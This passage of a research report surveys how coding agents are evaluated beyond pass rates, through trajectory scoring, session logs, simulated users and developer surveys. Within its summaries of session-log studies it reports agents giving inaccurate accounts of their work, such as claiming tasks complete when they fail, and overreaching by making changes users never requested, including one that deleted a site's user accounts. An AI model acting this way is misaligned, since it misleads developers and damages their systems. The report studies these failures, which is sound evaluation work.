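| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
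| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |

GPT-4o has the lowest pass rate but ranks third for quality, which counts only passing runs. The quality ranking is the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so GPT-4o probably doesn't rank third just because it solved only the easy tasks, where clean work is easier too.

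Claude Opus 4.6 moves the other way, from third to sixth. It had 35 Lucky Passes in 187 passing runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had one in 196. About half of the 35 were very short runs in which the agent edited the code and stopped without testing it. Opus 4.6 also passed less often than Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. Skipped checks may have contributed, although the two models differ in many other ways.

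GPT-4.1 produced 18 of the 42 brute-force runs and all five cases of excessive exploration. The two Codex models produced 26 of the 41 incomplete fixes. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyses 143,209 runs and finds that agents with nearly equal results can work differently, and that these differences are reproducible across repositories and programming languages. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) combines data from runs with their results to estimate an agent's full benchmark score from a subset of the tasks.

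### How far to trust the Lucky label

The formula for the tiers mostly measures how closely a run resembles other agents' solutions. The four components that make this comparison, coverage, stages, sequence and overlap, account for 65 of the 100 points. A passing run with perfect coherence but no points on those four would score 35 and count as Lucky.

This happened to some good runs. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex worked on a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool. It found the right file, reproduced the bug with a script, fixed it and checked the fix, much like run A of the leap-day example. The run scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues put it among the 15 Lucky Passes that are valid but different. Leaving those 15 out lowers the Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

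The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues call the cutoff of 70 a reporting convention. The cutoff of 47 comes from the pilot runs, where a score of 46.4 on $f$ best separated passes from failures. They rounded it up and applied it to $q$, which has different weights, leaves out timing and gives every passing run ten extra points. A Lucky Pass is therefore, very roughly, a passing run that looks like a failing one. Such runs are reasonable to look for, but the label isn't an independent measure of good engineering.

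The usual signs of messy work don't match the tiers well either. Regression loops, where the agent keeps returning to earlier work, appeared in 47.6% of Ideal runs but only 18.0% of Lucky ones. Redundant steps and cyclic patterns were also more than twice as common in Ideal runs. Length explains part of this, since a run of three actions is too short to contain a loop. Blind retries were about equally common in both tiers, but they wasted 11.4 actions on average in the Lucky runs that had them, against 2.7 in the Ideal ones. AgentLens also flagged missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, although only 57 of the 122 contained no verification.

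Ten tasks account for 63.1% of the Lucky Passes. One bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests, accounts for 16 Lucky Passes, and at least two of those look like data errors. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never changed the library. In the other, GPT-4.1 took 34 actions, all reading or searching, and edited nothing. Both runs count as passing, so either the tests pass without a fix or the log is missing an edit. In either case, the run would not be a lucky solution.

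The comparison between models is more reliable than the overall Lucky rate. That rate fell to 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs from a different selection of passing runs and kept each model's own runs out of the graphs that scored it. Excluding a model's own runs barely changed the quality ranking, and the order of models by Lucky rate stayed the same without the valid but different solutions. The gap between 0.5% and 23.2% is too large for these problems to explain easily. However, all eight models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models behave.

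Sahoo and colleagues suggest using the scores to choose training examples or as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they tested neither. They describe an experiment that would test the first use by training one copy of a model on high-scoring passing runs and another on the same number of randomly chosen passing runs, then comparing the two on new tasks. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) describes the joint effect of the quality and quantity of training runs on a model's performance as a central but underexplored question.

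### Where failed runs go wrong

Failing runs also differ in ways that a test result can't show. AgentLens classed 54.9% of them as close enough to a known solution that a local mistake might explain the failure. *TRAJEVAL* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates such mistakes more directly by comparing each run with the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers adopted. The study analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

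The analysis divides a run into search (the files the agent opened), read (the functions it saw) and edit (the functions it changed). It computes precision and recall at each stage. Precision is the share of what the agent touched that the reference patch also changes, and recall is the share of what the reference patch changes that the agent touched. If a patch changes two functions and the agent reads 40 functions including both, its recall at the read stage is 1 and its precision is 0.05.

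That example is close to typical. Agents examined about 22 times as many functions as they needed to, or 17 to 25 times depending on the harness. "Needed" here covers only functions that the reference patch changes, so a programmer who also reads the code that calls a faulty function, to see what the fix might break, would get a low precision score for careful work. When Kim and colleagues widened the reference to include direct callers and callees, it covered about twelve files for every file the patch changed. Agents opened eight to ten files per task on average, which seems reasonable by that standard. But they missed most of the neighbouring files, so some of their reading was probably wasted.

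Precision also had little to do with success. In a statistical model that predicted which runs would pass, recall had much more weight than precision at every stage, and recall at the edit stage had the most. On one Django task, GPT-5 read 90 functions to fix one, and passed. Penalizing unnecessary reading would lower this run's process score, even though the reading only used more tokens and did not damage the code.

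The test result doesn't show large differences between failures. One Django issue required changes to four functions in three files. GPT-5 found all the files and read all four functions, but changed only some of the functions. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, never found the files. Both runs scored 0. Advice about making the remaining changes would have been useful to GPT-5 but not to Qwen3-32B.

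In the revised version of the paper, most of GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench Verified came from writing the wrong code after editing at least half of the right functions. The first version had concluded that its main weakness was editing the wrong places. The revised version sorts each failed run by the first stage (searching, reading or editing) at which recall falls below one half. Of GPT-5's 163 failures in the SWE-agent harness, 68% got past all three stages, 21% failed at editing, and 11% failed at searching or reading. For Qwen3-8B, 41% of failures were at searching. On a different benchmark, PolyBench, GPT-5 failed most often at reading.

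*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also finds that locating the bug is often not the main obstacle. Agents identified the right files in 72–81% of failed runs. Failed runs were also consistently longer and varied more in length than successful ones.

Kim and colleagues then examined 914 failures in which the agent had reached the right functions. In 39.7% of them, it made several edits there without settling on a fix, or wrote nearly the right fix and then spoiled it. For example, when working on a date-handling bug in Django, GPT-5 edited the right lines twice, incorrectly both times. Its next two edits failed because they referred to text it had already replaced. It then changed an unrelated file and submitted that. The final patch doesn't show that the agent had found the right code.

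In 97 of the 914 failures, the agent wrote something close to the reference patch and later overwrote or broke it, typically within about six steps. In five of these, the intermediate code matched the reference patch except for spacing, and it passed when Kim and colleagues ran the full tests on it. Outcome supervision gives these runs a 0, the same as a run that never found the right file, and GRPO would make their correct edits less likely along with everything else they did.

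The failure labels are less reliable than the test results. A second author labelled 100 of these failures without seeing the automatic labels, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on three broad classes but only 0.68 on six finer ones. In every disagreement over the broad classes, the author flagged thrashing or a spoiled fix and the automatic rule did not, so the 39.7% figure is more likely too low than too high.

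### Turning the record into feedback

Kim and colleagues also tested whether these signals could help an agent while it works. When the agent opened a file or function from the reference patch, their modified SWE-agent harness added a line to the tool's output marking the code as relevant. Once the agent had seen every relevant file, the harness added an instruction to go ahead with the fix. The messages did not name files or flag wrong turns. GPT-5 solved 4.6 percentage points more tasks and Qwen3-Coder-480B 2.2 points more. Both gains were statistically significant, and costs fell by 20–31%.

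This feedback comes from the answer key, so the agent learns when it can stop searching, which nobody knows while a bug is still open. The experiment shows that agents can benefit from accurate feedback on their search, but it does not show that anyone can supply such feedback in practice.

As a substitute, the revised paper treats a file as relevant if at least three of six other models opened it when they worked on the same task. Only about half of the files selected this way were in the reference patch. GPT-5 solved 39 tasks that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved, a net gain of 15 tasks out of 500, or 3.0 percentage points. This gain could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the method requires several other models to attempt the task first.

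Graphectory, by Liu and colleagues, monitors a run without a reference patch. It turns the run into a graph in which each distinct action is a node, so repeated actions form loops. They first used it on 4,000 finished runs by four models in SWE-agent and OpenHands. Failed runs had larger graphs with more backtracking, but passing runs were often inefficient too. They then used it on runs in progress. When it detected a problem, it sent the agent a diagnostic message and, where possible, undid the last steps. On 86 cases that had repeatedly gone wrong, this raised the rate of solved issues by 11.9% on average. The gain across a whole benchmark would be smaller, because most runs would have less to correct. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) also detects faults without a reference patch, but only in finished runs.

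### What better tests would catch

AgentLens labels about a third of the Lucky Passes, 41 patches, as incomplete fixes. If the labels are right, stronger tests would expose the faulty code, as well as the special case in run B, without anyone reading the runs. But AgentLens labels a fix incomplete partly because it overlaps little with other solutions, so some of these patches may be correct. Running new tests on them would show how many are wrong.

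In the minimal, brute-force and excessive runs, by contrast, the final code may be good. These 66 runs make up 5.8% of all passing runs, compared with 3.6% for incomplete fixes. On these rough figures, better tests would catch a little over a third of the Lucky Passes that represent a real fault.

Liu and colleagues describe two models that fixed the same Django bug with almost the same patch. One edited the file line by line, repeated a failed edit twice, and ran its reproduction test before submitting. The other made a single edit and submitted it without running anything. Neither ran the project's existing tests to check whether the change had broken something else. Testing the code could not show how each model worked, and a grader given only the patches would have almost nothing to distinguish them by, although many programmers would want to correct both models.

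Some process faults can also be found without reading the run. A token count would reveal the agent that used 2.6 million tokens on one line. A harness that ran the tests after every edit could have saved the five lost solutions, although Kim and colleagues estimate that a naive version would multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. Faults such as skipped checks and guesswork do require reading the run, because the result is right this time but the method may fail on the next task.

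AgentLens can only find such faults if other agents avoid them. It builds its graph of good work from five passing runs, all by language models in one harness. If none of those models asks what an ambiguous request means or runs the wider test suite, the graph has no step for either, and a run loses no points for leaving them out. An agent could get an Ideal score and still do things that the person who asked for the fix would object to.

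## Session logs: how developers correct agents at work

Users judge a coding agent by what they wanted, which other agents' solutions may not reveal. Session logs record these judgements because they include every message a developer sent in reply to the agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the first large public collection of such logs and measures how often users object.

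Developers contribute by installing a logging tool from the company Entire.io and agreeing to publish their sessions. The tool saves each transcript in the project's repository and links it to the resulting commits (saved changes to the code). It also records whether the agent or the human wrote each committed line. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories that use the tool and keep adding new sessions. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

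### What users ask for

A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour (18.2% of prompts). These requests produce no patch, so tests can't grade the answers. Version control accounted for 12.6% of prompts, and writing new code and debugging for 12.1% each. Another 31.5% fitted no specific category, in some cases because the model was given each prompt without the surrounding conversation.

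Many users also specify the task as they go. Baumann and colleagues classified the user in each session by behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and precisely corrects how the agent pursues it. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent the whole task at the start, so it leaves out these corrections.

### Corrections, rejections and failure reports

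Another model read each prompt together with the preceding conversation and labelled it as ordinary progress or as one of three kinds of pushback:

- In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field that was already available.
- In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work. One user reverted changes that the agent had committed and asked for a completely different approach.
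- In a failure report, the user says that something doesn't work. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature, which was still broken.

Failure reports are evaluative feedback on the outcome. A bare "undo that" is also evaluative, while a correction is usually directive. A correction can concern the code or the way the agent works, and SWE-chat's labels don't record which, so they show how often users object but not what share of those objections concern process.

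Baumann and colleagues count interruptions separately. In one session, the user asked for a README change, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request. Interruptions often come before the agent has changed any code. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning, although this tool makes up only 0.1% of all calls. These users were probably objecting to the plan, and a grade of the final code can't reflect that objection because the agent never carried out the plan.

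### How often users push back

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5% (50.2% in total). The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the committed code, and it stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

A user who changes their mind also counts as making a correction (the labelling instructions include the example "on second thought, skip the tests"), so the agent wasn't necessarily wrong half the time. The labels are also rough. Two people who independently labelled 90 prompts agreed on 94% of them about whether the user was pushing back. But the model that labelled the full dataset, which Baumann and colleagues chose partly for its low cost, matched the human label on only 79 of 100 prompts, and on 67 when it also had to name the right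 kind of pushback. If it is equally accurate on the whole dataset and all its errors go in one direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

Agents can still succeed when developers push back often. A language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for how well the agent met the user's requests. But the worst sessions are probably missing, because the log doesn't reach the public repository if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. If developers had abandoned a fifth of all sessions and each had scored zero, the mean rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

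Users also overlook faults. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 where humans wrote everything. Users still kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. The code may have suited them better, or they may have looked at it less closely. An agent that learned only from users' objections would learn little about faults that users don't notice.

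### Seven forms of breakdown

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Developers had exported 14,789 of these sessions with a tool called SpecStory, mostly from code editors such as Cursor, and the other 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues counted only episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer objected to it in the conversation.

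GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and described each such episode it found, quoting the log as evidence, which produced 29,896 records. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each record and kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave the extraction an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness.

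The discarded records show a weakness of language models as judges of process. In 39% of them, the model had faulted the agent, for example for taking a step nobody had requested, but the developer had not objected. Some of these developers may have been annoyed and said nothing. Still, the model was applying its own standards, and a process reward model could easily do the same.

Tang and colleagues derived seven forms of breakdown from samples of the records, and GPT-5.4 then labelled all the episodes. Its labels matched the experts' 84% of the time. About 30% of episodes show more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%. This report adds the last column below, which sorts the forms by where a grader would have to look.

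| Form | Share of episodes | Example | Where it is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | The agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to | Final code or run, depending on the constraint |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | The developer asks for pagination and gets infinite scroll | Final code, if the grader knows what the developer wanted |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | The agent confirms that all ten tasks are complete, and the feature then fails because a database column is missing | Final report, compared with the code or the run |
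| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | A new test expects the year 1961 where the function returns 1936 | Final code |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blames build errors on outdated settings, but they come from the current code | Run |
| Overreach | 10.20% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format | Final code, unless someone has undone the change |
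| Execution error | 2.87% | The agent uses Bash syntax in PowerShell, a different command line | Run |

Ordinary tests reliably catch only faulty implementation. Detecting the three other forms (inaccurate self-reporting, wrong diagnosis and execution errors) requires the run or the agent's report. Together, these three occur in between 22.6% and 37.0% of episodes, depending on how much they overlap. The full share of process faults must be higher, because some violated constraints also leave no trace in the code. The changed lines show when a developer asked for a minimal database change and got a full migration, but they don't show whether the agent waited for approval before marking tasks as done.

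Misread intent is harder to catch with better tests alone. A test for page buttons would have caught the infinite scroll, but whoever wrote it would have had to know that the developer wanted page buttons. In 44.1% of these episodes, the request left out something important, and the developer first stated it clearly when objecting. The agent could have asked about it, but a reviewer would have to look at the run to see whether it did.

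AgentLens, which scores runs by their similarity to successful ones, measures neither the most common complaint nor the third most common. Both grew as a share of all breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, while the shares of faulty implementation, wrong diagnosis and overreach fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour correct code because it is easier to measure than obedience or honesty, but they did not test this. The overall rate of breakdowns also fell over that period, so agents did not necessarily break instructions more often.

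The setting also makes a large difference. Violated constraints appeared in 49.5% of episodes from command-line agents and 32.3% of those from code editors. Faulty implementation was more common in editors, appearing in 22.9% of episodes compared with 8.5% for command-line agents. Developers who work in an editor may see the code more directly and complain about it more, while those who use command-line agents tend to delegate larger jobs. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also used different agents for different work.

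Most breakdowns only wasted time and reduced trust. GPT-5.4 classified 90.5% of episodes this way and found only 11 with damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent's change to a cloud configuration recreated the system holding a website's user accounts, and the developer reported that the existing user data was gone. The agent's next version would have deleted the accounts again. Tests of the repository would not detect this loss, because the data was never in the repository.

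### How far the two studies agree

The two studies are not independent, because SWE-chat supplied 28% of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed and more than two thirds of their command-line sessions. Both studies cover developers who chose to publish their work, which leaves out most company code. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

Two studies of session logs report rates that differ by a factor of about nine. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdowns per user turn in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 46% of turns in SWE-chat. One breakdown can lead to several rounds of pushback, which explains part of the gap. Tang and colleagues also discarded every record that the log didn't clearly support, while the SWE-chat instructions tell the labelling model to lean towards pushback when an unclear message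 contains words such as "wrong" or "revert". The SWE-chat figure is roughly how often users redirect the agent, while Tang and colleagues count only the departures from the request that the log demonstrates.

The measured rate of dishonest reports depends just as much on definitions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research lab Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues' figure of 22.58% is a share of breakdowns, not of sessions, and it includes agents that were mistaken about whether their code worked.

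Neither study can count the errors that developers fix without comment. A developer may correct a small coding error by hand but will usually reply when an agent ignores an instruction. Both studies therefore probably overrepresent violated constraints relative to minor coding errors.

The logs also show a resolution in only 9.33% of breakdown episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. These percentages can't be extended to the other episodes, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes, and a problem that the agent fixed by itself may never have led to a complaint.

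### Why Anthropic finds more questions from the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) seems to contradict SWE-chat. In its sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while in SWE-chat interruptions were more common than questions. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising but do not explain it. In the Anthropic sample, the agent also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

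The most likely explanation is that the two studies count different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate agent stops with calls to AskUserQuestion, a tool that gives the user a set of options. Their dataset contains 8,601 such calls, or nearly 4 for every 100 prompts, close to the reported rate of about 3% in Claude Code. If they count only these calls, they miss questions that an agent asks in an ordinary message, such as "Which version do you prefer?"

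Anthropic had Claude read the context of each stop and group the reasons, which gives a much broader category. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%. Only 13% of stops concerned vague or incomplete requests. Another 12% were to request passwords or other access, and 11% were to request approval. Many of these stops could be plain-text messages.

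The samples also differ. Anthropic drew on its whole user base in late 2025 and early 2026, while SWE-chat covers volunteers with public repositories from January 2026 onwards. Neither figure measures whether the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic's data also suggests that interruption rates are hard to use as a grade for the agent. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when needed, so a low interruption rate can reflect an inattentive user rather than a good agent. According to Claude's labels, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. In another 14%, users already had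 enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Training an agent to avoid all interruptions would penalize it for that 14% too.

### Simulated users built from logs

Researchers can also use logs to test new agents, but they can't just replay the old user messages. A complaint that the agent committed too early wouldn't apply to an agent that hasn't committed anything. Several recent benchmarks therefore use a language model to play the user.

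Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 recorded sessions into tasks, 48 of them from SWE-chat. For each task, the simulated user has a list of what the real user wanted and the conditions that led to each message. After every turn by the new agent, it either sends a message or stays silent. A language model grades the final code against a rubric, and a separate measure counts how much correction the agent needed:

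$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

In a correction, the user says that the work is wrong or incomplete, while in a nudge the user only hints at it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the time with a User Correction of 1.38, and MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% of the time with 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between pass rate and User Correction was −0.92. This correlation partly results from how the measure is defined, because an agent that gets more wrong gives the simulated user more to correct. User Correction shows how much effort a result requires from the user, but it is not an independent measure of how well the agent works.

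The grading accidentally produced better evidence about process. Wu and colleagues also graded the patches from the original sessions, and only 78% passed. About 35% of the goals these patches missed were process requirements that no patch can meet, such as finding the cause before editing or explaining the change to the user. The rubrics had taken these requirements from the recorded sessions, so at least some users evidently care about the same things that the invented rubric for the leap-day bug covers.

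*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 tasks with complete descriptions from existing benchmarks and gives the descriptions to a simulated user, modelled on the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat. This user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and reveals the requirements a few at a time. The final code is still graded for correctness with the original tests and rubrics.

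Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given the full description and 26.7% when working with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%. Coding errors and forgotten requirements were the most common problems in the failed runs, each making up about a third of the labels. In 12% of the labels, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the agent was not to blame.

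The score also depends on which model plays the user. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of the tasks when GPT-5.5 played the user and 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's work far more often and gave more detailed criticism. With only 75 tasks, chance could account for much of the 8-point gap. Raghavendra and colleagues also ran the fully specified versions only once, so small differences between agents in this benchmark mean little. *SWE-Journey* (2026) extends the approach to longer tasks and four types of user drawn from real interactions.

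These benchmarks are evidence about users only if the simulated users resemble real ones. Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a plausible reply may still differ from what that user would have written.

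Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, ran a stricter comparison on 89 recorded sessions. At each point where the real user had replied, several simulators wrote a reply, and a language model rated how similar each was to the real one in content and style. Their own simulator, also called SWE-WhatIf, keeps a list of the user's goals, the criteria for meeting each one, and the situations in which the user would raise or drop it.

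They also tested whether the simulators respond to how an agent behaves. One agent had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and another had instructions to avoid them. A faithful simulator should lead to better results for the agent that avoids them. Kim and colleagues scored each replay by multiplying the share of goals met, $s$, by a factor for the user's effort:

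$$s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

Here $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the first request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but the simulated user had to send seven messages where the real user sent four, the agent scores 0.8 × 5/8, or 0.5.

| Simulator | Similarity of one reply (0–100) | Similarity of three replies in a row (0–100) | Win rate of the agent that avoids the actions | Most common error |
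|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-INTERACT | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% | Requests extra work (70.2% of replays) |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% | Stays passive where the real user stepped in (96.1%) |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% | Requests extra work (52.2%) |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was clearly above the 50% expected by chance. With the other two simulators, an agent that repeated the behaviour users had complained about did almost as well as one that avoided it. Scores from those simulators are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular user would accept how an agent works. The comparison comes from SWE-WhatIf's own developers, and it is somewhat unfair to SWE-INTERACT, whose simulated user is meant to represent a type of developer, not a specific person.

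Kim and colleagues then asked 16 people to judge simulated versions of themselves. The participants marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Several found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three said they would not have kept insisting on the same point.

All of these simulators inherit the gaps in the logs. Wu and colleagues wanted tasks that run on one machine, so they excluded sessions whose main purpose was to deploy software or change a live service, which is the kind of work the agent was doing when it deleted the user accounts. SWE-WhatIf assumes that the real user was satisfied with anything they didn't object to. If a new agent makes a mistake that the recorded agent never made, the simulated user may let it pass because it has no basis for a complaint. To learn what developers think but leave unsaid, researchers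 have to ask them or watch them work.

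## Surveys, observed work and expert labelling: what reviewers comment on

To find the judgements that session logs don't record, researchers have asked developers about their habits, watched them work, and had experts label every step of a run.

### When developers step in

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 124 were recruited through social media posts and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. About half used coding agents every day, 79% used Claude Code, and 64% lived in the United States.

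Of these developers, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. They gave these reasons, and each person could choose several:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
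| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A reviewer could find most unrequested changes in the final patch. A misunderstanding may also show up there, but by then the agent has done all the work that followed from it, so developers have a reason to watch for it early.

Overreach looks much rarer in the session logs, where Tang and colleagues found it in only 10% of breakdowns. This is compatible with the survey figure, which is the share of developers who step in for this reason at all. Half of all developers can run into a problem that makes up a small share of breakdowns.

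Wu and colleagues also asked developers when the agent should pause and check in. Answers included changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and ambiguous instructions (57%). Developers tended to want pauses where they had needed to step in before. Among those who step in when the agent misunderstands the task, 66% wanted it to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Those who step in over unrequested changes were more likely to want a pause when the agent departs from its plan (59% against 34%). The researchers found no such link for risky commands.

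Another question asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and let them answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In two thirds of the 175 usable responses, developers asked for more reliable work. In 35%, they asked for changes to the process that a better patch would not provide: agents that show what they are doing and why, or that ask instead of guessing.

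Developers differ widely in how closely they want to supervise agents. Respondents rated how independently they let agents work in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and variation in each developer's own habits. One developer may therefore object to a run that another would accept, which makes it harder to write a single rubric for good process.

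Developers also seem to watch some parts of the process much less closely than others. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code, but 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, and the difference from other developers could be due to chance. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that quick approval can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions. Still, a developer who comments in detail on an agent's code may have little to say about its commands.

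All of this is self-reported. Wu and colleagues also removed 251 of the 583 submissions they received because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes, which may have excluded some honest answers. The main estimates were in the same direction in both recruitment channels.

### Watching developers at work

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft employees work on 33 open issues in open-source projects they had already contributed to. The participants thought aloud and sent 269 prompts to the agent in the code editor Cursor. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current agents, but the participants' reviewing habits may have changed less.

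Developers followed the agent live for 84% of prompts but stopped it early for only 11%. They stopped it 39% of the time when it made more than three edits or commands, and 9% of the time otherwise. When the agent had changed code, they read the changed lines afterwards in 67% of responses. They went back over how it had gathered its information after only 7% of responses. If developers don't object to a poor search while it is happening, they will probably never mention it.

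Much of the participants' criticism never reached the agent. They tested or debugged by hand on 21 of the 33 issues and wrote or edited code by hand on 14. One developer noticed that a test command was taking unusually long and knew from experience that the tests must be failing, but didn't tell the agent and worked on the issue alone until the agent detected the failure. A session log would show no pushback, even though the developer spotted the problem first.

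Some of the prompts participants wrote to the agent only passed on what was already visible, such as "There are build errors in your solution". Others contained expert knowledge that the agent could not have found in the issue or the test output, such as which version limits the project normally sets. Participants included expert knowledge in 49% of prompts that asked for a new change and in 65% of those that asked for a correction. For the 12 participants in managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. Like the developers in the session logs, participants often stated a requirement only after the agent had missed it.

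Participants resolved 14 of the 22 issues on which they supplied expert knowledge and 2 of the 7 on which they didn't. They also succeeded more often when they gave the agent one subtask at a time (83%) than when they gave it the whole issue (38%). These comparisons are suggestive at best, because participants chose their own approach and those who knew the repository well supplied expert knowledge more often. Familiarity with the code could therefore explain part of the difference.

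One participant gave feedback as questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences. A question like this is neither evaluative nor directive, because it makes the agent look for the fault itself. The participant solved the issue and also found some unnecessary type checks in the existing code. Another participant complained that the agent reverted its change whenever someone called it wrong, which made its answers harder to trust. An agent that gives in to every objection gains little from evaluative feedback, because it never works out whether the objection was right.

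### Böckeler's list of interventions

Birgitta Böckeler, a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, wrote down where she had to correct coding agents over several months of regular use. Thoughtworks' *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) groups her examples by how far the damage would spread if nobody intervened. Several examples involve Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

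| Misstep | Example | What it would harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent changed a Docker build's architecture settings, but the fault lay in copied packages built for the wrong architecture | The developer's own speed |
| Too much work up front | It tried to convert all interface components at once instead of starting with one | The team's current work |
| Brute-force fix | A build ran out of memory, and the agent raised the limit without asking why the build needed so much | The team's current work |
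| Misunderstood requirements | It jumped to the wrong conclusion when the request lacked detail | The team's current work |
| Redundant tests | It wrote new tests for behaviour that existing tests already covered | Long-term maintenance |
| Lack of reuse | It built an interface component that already existed elsewhere | Long-term maintenance |

The higher memory limit is a realistic counterpart to run B of the leap-day example. If the build then succeeds, grading by outcome treats the problem as solved, and someone else has to find the cause later without knowing why the limit was raised. Converting everything at once is a different kind of fault. The finished code might be excellent, but if the chosen technology doesn't work, the agent has wasted far more effort than a trial with one component would have taken.

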